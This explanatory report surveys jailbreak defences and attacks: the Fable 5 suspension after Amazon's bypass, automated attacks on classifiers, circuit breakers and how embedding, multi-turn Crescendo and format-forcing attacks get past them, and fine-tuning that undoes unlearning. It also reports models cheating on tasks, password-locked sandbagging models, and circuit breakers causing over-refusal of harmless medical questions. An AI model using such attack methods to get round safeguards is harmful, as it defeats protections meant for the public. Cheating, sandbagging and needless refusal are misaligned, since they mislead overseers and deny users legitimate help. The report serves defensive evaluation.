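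FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 compares four models under the same conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) explains that the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks for each model. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the first cost an estimated $278 to find. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The random attacks alone produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini.

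The two strongest models therefore resist combinations of known techniques, which is an achievement given how easily the other two failed. This is a lower standard than withstanding a new attack designed to break them, and FAR.AI calls its test "a floor, not a ceiling". AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a cybersecurity jailbreak had already led the US government to restrict Fable 5 that June. The evidence suggests that experts now need hours to break the best-defended systems, compared with minutes for an earlier one, at least on the subjects their developers guard most closely.

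### Account bans and monitoring across requests

UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its automated attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute's help and developed measures against it. UK AISI welcomed this response but did not describe them or publish a retest, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well the measures work. The institute also withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method.

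Davies and colleagues doubt that better classifiers alone will solve the problem, because their method can search for weaknesses in a new classifier as it did in the old one. They recommend monitoring across many requests. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time treats each failed attempt in isolation. Monitoring all of an account's traffic would reveal hundreds of thousands of queries, many of them blocked, and the developer could close the account long before the attack was ready.

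Anthropic had also pointed to monitoring as a safeguard after its 2025 demo. The automated attack strengthens that argument because it requires more traffic than any ordinary customer produces. But the tests on exempt accounts measured the classifiers without monitoring, and neither UK AISI nor the companies have published a test that includes it. It is still unknown how many blocked queries an account can send before it is closed.

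Monitoring also works best while an attacker is still searching. The finished attack on Claude worked on questions not used in the search, so anyone who obtained a copy could use it with far fewer queries. Attackers who prepare on a replica create even less suspicious traffic. In FAR.AI's transfer experiment, the target system received at most 40 queries per question. The developer would have to rely on the classifier to catch such an attack in the conversation itself.

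## The dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the US government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Anthropic later accepted that researchers at Amazon had got past one of its safeguards, but denied that this made the model dangerous. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

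### From launch to suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to defend software. It added classifiers to Fable 5, the public version, to block hacking requests. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

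According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which here means a method that unblocks a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

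Within days, a hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past the safeguards. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that he claimed to have obtained harmful hacking and chemistry content by using several AI agents together. He also published what he described as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a jailbreak of its core safeguards, and it did not confirm that the prompt was genuine. The company publishes its system prompts itself and does not treat a leaked one as a security failure.

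Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had meanwhile found another way past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on it. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself.

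At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

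### What Amazon found and what the government relied on

Amazon says it does not share details of its discussions with governments, so most public information about its report comes from Anthropic. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

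The exploit demonstration makes the finding look more serious than the first description did. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should refuse, published in July, includes developing exploits, which the company classes as high-risk work that defenders also do. Anthropic still considered this a borderline case of routine defensive work because weaker models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance its prompts gave.

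Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Her view carries some weight because she saw the evidence, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

The government's directive gave no details of its security concern. Amazon's report appears to have been the main evidence, but several parts of the story come only from one side or from unnamed sources.

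| Claim | Who made it | Reply or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused | White House adviser David Sacks, publicly; unnamed officials gave similar accounts | A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | An unnamed source quoted by Politico | Amazon would not discuss it |
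| A Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak | Unnamed sources quoted by Semafor, who described a government suspicion | The evidence is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it |
| The government knew of the planned launch and did not object | A source close to Anthropic | This does not show that officials knew of the weakness |
| Weaker models could do the same work | Anthropic, from its own tests | Anthropic published no success rates |

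Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

### What Anthropic changed

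Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but this figure doesn't cover versions adapted to avoid the classifier. Anthropic also wrote that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no figures from those tests.

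When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found, so a blocked user might still get the help they wanted. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the help was harmless, but it also means the new classifier may have done little to improve security. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

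The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. It is unclear whether the new classifier or the promises did more to persuade the government.

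### Whether these were jailbreaks

Pliny's claim raises the question of which part of the system an attacker has to beat. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse harmful requests, and the classifiers are a separate barrier. A user might get the model to comply and still receive nothing dangerous because a classifier blocks the reply. Anthropic could then reasonably answer that its safety claim covers the whole system, which the user has not beaten.

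But Anthropic also describes its safeguards as layers that work together to protect the public, and an attacker who gets past one has less left to do. For example, UK AISI's automated attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still needed an ordinary jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals. A technique like the one Pliny claimed could provide that jailbreak.

Testing the whole system is the better way to check a claim about what users can obtain, but developers should apply this standard even when the results are unfavorable to them. By that standard, Anthropic should have counted the apparent universal jailbreak that a programming error allowed in its first bug bounty.

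Amazon's researchers did receive output that the classifiers should have blocked, but Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what an attacker gains. If Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, finds the same flaws, blocking Fable 5 stops people who want to repair their own code without stopping attackers. Moussouris similarly said that defenders cannot keep up with attackers unless AI models help them find and repair flaws.

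The government had reason to worry about what else the technique could do. The flaws in Amazon's report were simple enough for weaker models to find, but Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. With the technique, Fable 5 might have found flaws in harder code that no other public model could find. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

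Anthropic wrote that Amazon's technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Testers could investigate this claim by using the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 is known to find, but Anthropic described no such test. Its comparison with other models covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it is stronger evidence that the reported output was harmless than that the technique was harmless.

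Anthropic also stressed that the jailbreak was narrow. This is a good defence of its launch claim, which was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But the government was deciding whether the model should stay available, and a narrow jailbreak could still matter for that decision.

Anthropic usually justifies concentrating on universal jailbreaks by arguing that a weapon-maker needs correct help at many stages. That argument is weaker for hacking, because a single unknown flaw in widely used software could cause serious damage. Anthropic acknowledges this in its proposed severity scale, which allows a higher rating for such a flaw even if the jailbreak used to find it is narrow.

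Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, however, includes no flaw of that kind. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled a model for having one would have to stop nearly all new releases. This is the company's best argument against the suspension, because a rule that any bypass justifies a recall would treat trivial and catastrophic findings alike.

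The public evidence suggests that the government overreacted, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the jailbreak "minor" at most, but acknowledges very limited knowledge of the details. Gleave describes a wider problem in which developers dispute the severity of outside testers' reports, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

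### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

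*Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. *Breadth* is the number of targets or tasks it works on. *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

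The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, the forum's scale scores four measures, which closely match those of the other scale, from zero to three. Both scales are for hacking, but the library chatbot from the earlier sections can illustrate the method. Suppose a reader posts on a public forum a one-line trick that makes the chatbot reveal the ending of one particular novel. The table scores the trick twice, once for an old novel and once for an unreleased one.

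| Measure | Old novel | Unreleased novel |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because plot summaries are online | 3, because the reader learns as much as an unguarded chatbot would reveal |
| Breadth | 0, because it works on one book | 0, because it works on one book |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3, because a beginner can use it at once | 3, because a beginner can use it at once |
| Discoverability | 3, because anyone can look it up | 3, because anyone can look it up |

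The trick is equally easy in both cases, but with the old novel it gives the reader nothing new. In that case, the trick's high scores for ease and discoverability would not count under Anthropic's draft. If the trick also revealed other readers' borrowing records, which are an unrelated kind of secret, its breadth score on the Forum's scale would rise from zero to three.

If Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's position that a jailbreak is not serious if its output is available elsewhere. This is a sensible way to decide which reports need an urgent response, but it does not settle whether a safeguard worked as the developer claimed. The library's promise that its chatbot would not reveal endings failed when the chatbot revealed one, even if the reader could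 have found that ending online. The Forum also cautions that a score of zero does not mean developers should ignore a jailbreak.

Scores can also change without any change in the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but today the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner detects it. A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Whoever chooses those tools has considerable influence over the score, and in June Anthropic made the comparison itself.

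Neither scale is yet an agreed standard. The Forum invited comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Tom's Hardware notes that this version closely resembles Anthropic's draft and that Anthropic helped found the Forum, but could not confirm that the company helped write it.

### 0DIN's count and later tests

The security company 0DIN instead counted how many known jailbreaks still worked. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 jailbreaks from the company's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These figures suggest that Anthropic's models became much harder to break with old techniques. 0DIN runs a bug bounty and promotes a scanner for this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to jailbreaks that still work.

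Outsiders cannot check the count because 0DIN has not disclosed the catalogue. Hall does not give the catalogue's size, so readers cannot convert the figures into success rates. He also does not explain what an attack had to achieve to count as working. The suspension cut the test of Fable 5 short, so Hall calls 11 a minimum, and part of the drop from 91 may reflect the shorter test.

The catalogue is also a fixed set of attacks, so the fall from 130 to 11 is little evidence of resistance to new techniques. The 11 jailbreaks do not contradict Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, because Hall does not report that any of them worked across a whole domain. Hall also attributes the government's action to Pliny's jailbreak, whereas Anthropic, Axios and Nolan trace it to Amazon's report.

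FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is better outside evidence for Anthropic's claim. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which reports this result, came out on 29 July, four weeks after the model returned with its new classifier, so the result may not apply to the safeguards Anthropic launched in June.

There is little outside evidence on jailbreaks of the later Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes tests of 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The newest results on its front page in early December 2026 do not include Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. They do include GPT-6.2 Astra, for which a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of success on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between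 AI Models* reports that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 cheated on ordinary tasks 4.1% of the time, which is not a measure of jailbreaks. It also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken when attackers keep trying. Neither of those misuse benchmarks covers hacking, so even a full set of scores would not show whether the later models still have the weakness that Amazon reported.

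## Circuit breakers and other defences inside the model

Some defences change the model itself, which safeguard classifiers do not. They retrain it so that it has difficulty producing harmful text even after an attacker has got it to stop refusing. The best known is circuit breakers, which Nasr and colleagues included in their retest of twelve defences. Researchers at Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, introduced the method in June 2024. They released their code and models, and outsiders were attacking the models by July.

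### How the training works

A language model converts each word fragment into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the list using the surrounding text. The list a layer produces is the model's internal representation of the text at that point. In Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model with downloadable weights, each list has 4,096 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Texts with related meanings tend to produce arrows that point in similar directions.

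In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of a language model to change its internal representations of harmful text and keep those of harmless text the same. They used one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. In some harmful examples, they deleted the user's request and kept only the answer, because a model that sees the request is likely to refuse before it reaches the harmful part.

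Training minimises

L = *c*ₛ · max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *c*ᵣ · ‖*r* − *r*′‖

Here *h* is the original model's representation of a harmful text and *h*′ is the copy's. The cosine is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term pushes the copy's arrow away from the original direction. In the second term, *r* and *r*′ are the two models' representations of a harmless text, and ‖*r* − *r*′‖ is the distance between them. At step *t* of *T*, the weights are

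*c*ₛ = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c*ᵣ = α · *t*/2*T*

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10, so the weight on the harmful text falls from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on the harmless text rises from 0 to 5. Training therefore concentrates first on disrupting harmful representations, then gives increasing weight to preserving the rest.

Suppose the arrows had only two dimensions, and the original model represented a harmful text as (4, 3) and a harmless one as (−1, 2). If the copy represents the harmful text as (5, 0) halfway through training, the cosine is (4 × 5 + 3 × 0)/(5 × 5) = 0.8. If it represents the harmless text as (−1, 2.5), the distance is 0.5. At that point the weights are 7.5 for the cosine and 2.5 for the distance, so the loss is 7.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 7.25.

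By the last step, the copy might represent the harmful text as (3, −4), which is at right angles to (4, 3), and the harmless one as (−1, 2.1). The loss is then 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Turning the harmful arrow further, to (−4, −3), would make the cosine −1, but the formula counts any negative cosine as zero, so this would not lower the loss.

Zou and colleagues applied the first term at two of the model's layers. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one high-end processor. When a circuit breaker trips, the model often writes nonsense, because its later layers receive numbers that no longer lead to a sensible next word.

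### What the developers claimed

Zou and colleagues called their method "attack-agnostic", meaning that it should stop new attacks as well as known ones. They reasoned that, whatever the attack, a model has to form a harmful representation before it can write a harmful answer. A developer would then need examples of harmful answers but would not need to predict the attacks. In their abstract, they promised protection "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks", without making the model less useful.

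The researchers tested the method on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, using plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model. Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%. The training data contained none of these attacks, although they had chosen their training settings using static attacks from a separate part of HarmBench.

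The most demanding test was an embedding attack. A model normally turns each word fragment into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. A white-box attacker can instead supply these numbers directly, choosing whichever work best, including ones that match no word fragment. This attack succeeded on 80.4% of requests against the original Llama-3 and 9.6% with circuit breakers. On Mistral, the rate fell from 92.1% to 15.7%. Gray Swan's own model, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with related methods and had an attack success rate of 0% on every test except the embedding attack, where the rate was 7.9%.

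The paper's conclusion narrows the claimed improvement to "single-turn conversations", in which the user sends one message and gets one answer. When the researchers trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model protected best against requests similar to its training examples. The method could therefore be independent of the attack only for kinds of harm that the examples covered.

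### The first outside tests

Confirm Labs, a research group, tested the protected Llama-3 within days of its release. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. When a user who was struggling to breathe with Covid asked for help finding treatment and added that they wanted to stay within the law, the model refused.

Zou and colleagues had measured over-refusal on 500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a rise from 2.2% to 6.2%. Confirm Labs found a similar rise, from 5.5% to 9%, on 200 WildChat requests, so the developers' figure appears sound. But most WildChat requests don't involve anything close to a forbidden subject. The method adds few refusals of harmless requests in everyday conversation, but many more in medicine, law or security, where harmless questions often contain alarming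 words.

Many automated attacks search for text that makes the model begin its answer with a stock phrase of agreement, on the assumption that it will then comply. Confirm Labs also tried an opening suited to the particular request, and the attack succeeded. The researchers called this a moderate weakness. They had found the opening on their fourth try and tested it on a single request, which proves that the weakness exists but not how common it is. An attack guided by the model's internal states worked more easily. One of the researchers still described circuit breakers as a major step forward.

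Later that month, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved the developers' embedding attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the numbers at each step, after noticing that the original was very sensitive to its settings. They also changed the search's starting text. The success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. When they sampled up to 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both models.

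The attack needs the model's weights, since a hosted chatbot accepts only text. Zou and colleagues called it "an unrealistically strong threat model", and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for models whose weights are secret. They add that unprotected models also fail completely, so the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers. But Zou and colleagues had used the attack to represent the worst case and reported low success rates for it, so running a better version was a fair way to check those rates.

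The results for a single answer are the fairest comparison, and they show that the developers' attack was too weak. The 100% result uses a much stricter standard. If the original attack had an independent 9.6% chance of success with each answer, it would succeed at least once in 20 answers 87% of the time (1 − 0.904^20), without any improvement. The stricter standard is realistic for an attacker who has the weights, because he can sample as many answers as he likes, but the 100% result is not directly comparable with the developers' 9.6%.

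### Tests by people

In August 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences for Llama-3, including circuit breakers, through an ordinary chat window with no access to the weights (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three red-teamers worked separately for at most 30 minutes each. A jailbreak counted as a success only if a second person and then GPT-4o confirmed it. GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had accepted against circuit breakers.

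The comparison in the table is with six automated attacks. It counts a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People | Average time per successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' tests) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
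| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |

Latent adversarial training, which also works inside the model, teaches it to behave well while trainers deliberately disturb its internal activations. DeRTa is a form of refusal training that teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The 51.7% for circuit breakers happens to match Schwinn and Geisler's figure for Llama-3, but the two tests are otherwise unrelated.

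Cygnet did best against automated attacks, so a developer who relied on those results alone would have chosen it over plain circuit breakers, even though people broke it more often. The red-teamers used Gray Swan's programming interface, which let a conversation continue after a circuit breaker tripped, whereas the public chat page ended it. Li and colleagues counted only jailbreaks that came before it tripped. Including later ones would have raised the jailbreak rate to 77.5%.

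People had some advantages over the automated attacks. They could adjust how random the model's answers were, and they could send several messages. About 92% of their successful jailbreaks needed more than one message. Li and colleagues warn against reading the two columns as a contest between people and machines. They also report no human result for unprotected Llama-3, so readers cannot tell from the table how much harder circuit breakers made the red-teamers' work. The times cover only successful attempts.

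The red-teamers' comments support what Confirm Labs found about over-refusal. One reported that the answer to a general question about what doctors do could turn into nonsense as soon as it mentioned disease. Another complained that a single nonsensical reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to start again.

Li and colleagues also attacked RMU, an earlier method that Li had helped develop. RMU is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by scrambling the model's representations of it. On 43 biosecurity questions, people recovered the knowledge at a rate 25.6 percentage points higher than the six automated attacks combined, so some of it had evidently remained in the model.

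### Why a conversation gets past the circuit breaker

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked for the cause in the model's representations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* studies Crescendo, an attack that moves towards a forbidden subject through a series of innocent-looking questions. A reader using it on the library chatbot might ask about the detective's methods, then about the clues, then about what one clue implied, without ever asking for the murderer's name.

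The researchers first automated the attack, making 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original Llama-3 and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. The effect varied widely between goals. Success on one fell from 55.6% to 7.1%. On another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%, though with 20 attempts that rise could easily be chance. The grading model sometimes accepted answers the researchers would have rejected, so they carried out five attacks by hand and used those for the rest of the study.

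They then trained a small classifier on Zou and colleagues' own single-turn examples to tell the protected model's representations of harmful text from those of harmless text. It correctly classified 99.9% of examples held back from training. Next they had the model read the final, harmful answer from each of the five conversations, unchanged, after different amounts of the preceding conversation. The classifier usually labelled less of the answer as harmful as they included more of the conversation, with the sharpest drop when they added just one earlier exchange. The harmful share rose again when they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing.

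In the two-dimensional example, training turned the arrow at (4, 3) and held the one at (−1, 2) in place. After an innocent conversation, the model's representation is near (−1, 2) when it writes the harmful answer, and the second term of the loss holds representations in that region in place. In these five conversations, the representation of a harmful answer depended heavily on what came before it, whereas Zou and colleagues had assumed it would be much the same however the attacker obtained the answer.

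The content of the messages mattered more than their number. When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single message, the representations were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. A defence that only counted messages would therefore miss the single-message version.

This explanation is plausible but rests on a small sample. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have picked up some difference between short and long conversations other than harmfulness. They also analysed only attacks that succeeded against the protected model. Conversations that registered as harmful would probably have tripped the circuit breaker and been left out of the sample, so failed attacks would have made a useful comparison.

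### How the developers responded

Zou and colleagues cooperated with their critics. Schwinn and Geisler thank them for their help, Gray Swan gave Scale AI permission to attack Cygnet, and Li and colleagues showed their results to the developers before publishing. Zou and colleagues also state that their paper is limited to single-turn conversations, which answers part of the criticism, because Scale AI's jailbreaks and Crescendo both use multiple turns.

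However, Zou and colleagues kept the broader wording in the abstract they published at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, months after these tests. They still promise protection against "powerful unseen attacks" and do not mention the limit. A reader who saw only the abstract would not learn that people had broken the method in ordinary conversation, or that a better-tuned version of the developers' own embedding attack had succeeded about half the time.

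The developers claimed that circuit breakers work regardless of the attack. Schwinn and Geisler disproved this within single-turn conversations, though only for attackers who have the weights. The developers' claim that the method doesn't reduce usefulness holds for ability tests and everyday requests but not for harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The success rates they measured for the ordinary attacks they ran have held up much better.

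### Does the method still make attacks harder?

The best evidence comes from later studies that ran the same attack with and without circuit breakers. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) followed up the weakness that Confirm Labs noticed in attacks with a fixed target phrase. Its attack samples the model's actual answers, has a grader score them for harm, and searches for a short string of text that makes harmful answers more likely. The search needs the model's weights, but unlike an embedding attack, it produces real text.

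The attack succeeded on 23% of 200 HarmBench requests against the protected Llama-3, compared with 2% for the standard version of the attack. The abstract gives a rise "from 2% to 50%", but the 2% covers all 200 requests, while the 50% covers only those on which the researchers had already beaten the unprotected model. For those requests, they began the search from the harmful answers they had already obtained. Geisler and colleagues explain this in the paper and note that the protected model's answers often descended into stuttering towards the end. Nasr and colleagues later reported 100% success with a reinforcement-learning attack.

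*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) tested circuit breakers against two attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench, another list of harmful requests. One attack rewrites the prompt, and the other exploits a feature that forces a model to answer in a fixed format, such as a form with set fields. The table shows these results beside others for the same two versions of Llama-3.

| Attack | Tested by | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
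|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient search | Zou and colleagues | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Rewritten prompts | *When Grammar Guides the Attack* | 82% | 6% |
| Forced answer format | *When Grammar Guides the Attack* | 84% | 32% |
| Search guided by a grader | Geisler and colleagues | 73% | 23% |
| Crescendo conversations | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 64.2% | 54.2% |

The rows use different requests and graders, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Circuit breakers sharply cut the success of every attack, including the adaptive one, except Crescendo. They also did well against an attack that generates many nonsense strings. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reports that, on a version of Llama 2 with circuit breakers, 200 such strings per request succeeded on none of 100 test requests and on 10 of 520 from AdvBench.

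The protection is weaker against an attacker who combines methods. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* also reports that the rewritten prompts and the forced format together got past the defence. The rewritten prompt apparently stops the harmful representation from forming, and the format then leads the model through the harmful content step by step.

Circuit breakers therefore make many automated attacks harder and add almost nothing to the developer's running costs, but they do little to slow a patient person typing attacks by hand. Attackers can choose whichever method is easiest, so the low percentages in the table are reassuring only if another defence, such as a classifier that reads the whole conversation, protects against attacks like Crescendo. All of these tests used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current products.

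### What followed

Other researchers have kept the idea behind circuit breakers but changed the loss function. Bullwinkel and colleagues name two such methods from 2025, Representation Bending and X-Boundary. X-Boundary is meant to address the two main complaints about circuit breakers, which are vulnerability to multi-turn jailbreaks and over-refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested neither method, and neither was among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Without an adaptive test by outsiders, the developers' results for both methods deserve the same caution as the original 3.8%.

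A second approach is to read the model's representations without changing them. Zou and colleagues found that a simple probe trained on the same examples as circuit breakers came fairly close to matching their performance, though they did not let attackers target the probe. Anthropic's later classifiers use a probe as their first check.

Researchers have also used circuit breakers to make a harder test for people who look for hidden abilities. The models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) perform badly unless the user supplies a password. Altering an ordinary locked model's internal values in a fixed way recovered 99% of its hidden performance. The same technique recovered none after the researchers added circuit breakers, and further training recovered at most 19%. The researchers claim only that circuit breakers defeat the fixed methods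 they tried, and note that embedding attacks tailored to each input break them.

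## Safeguards meant to survive retraining of open-weight models

The attacks on circuit breakers described so far left the model's weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change its weights by fine-tuning, or training it further on new examples. If the library released its chatbot as a file, a reader could run it at home without the library's filter and retrain it to reveal endings. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer of such a model can't restrict access to it or control its inputs and outputs. The developer also can't close a suspicious account, or recall the copies if the safeguard fails.

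Developers make three claims about the safety of open-weight models, and each needs a different kind of test. They may say that they have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, that its safeguards will survive retraining, or that even a retrained model would add little to the existing risk.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer knows something. Researchers often measure it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

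Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The methods were RMU, which Scale AI's red-teamers had also attacked, and NPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers. For comparison, they gave a third copy ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. They then fine-tuned each copy on ten examples that contained none of the supposedly removed knowledge. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions.

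| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | After ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model expert virology, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. With 1,000 such examples, all three copies recovered fully. Refusal training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge, held up better than RMU and slightly worse than NPO. RMU's developers had assumed an attacker without access to the weights, and had themselves reported that fine-tuning could undo the method.

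Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out what removal would require. Suppose the library wants its chatbot to forget whether the butler or the gardener did it. If the chatbot has truly forgotten, its weights should give no clue to which answer was correct. In symbols, the condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

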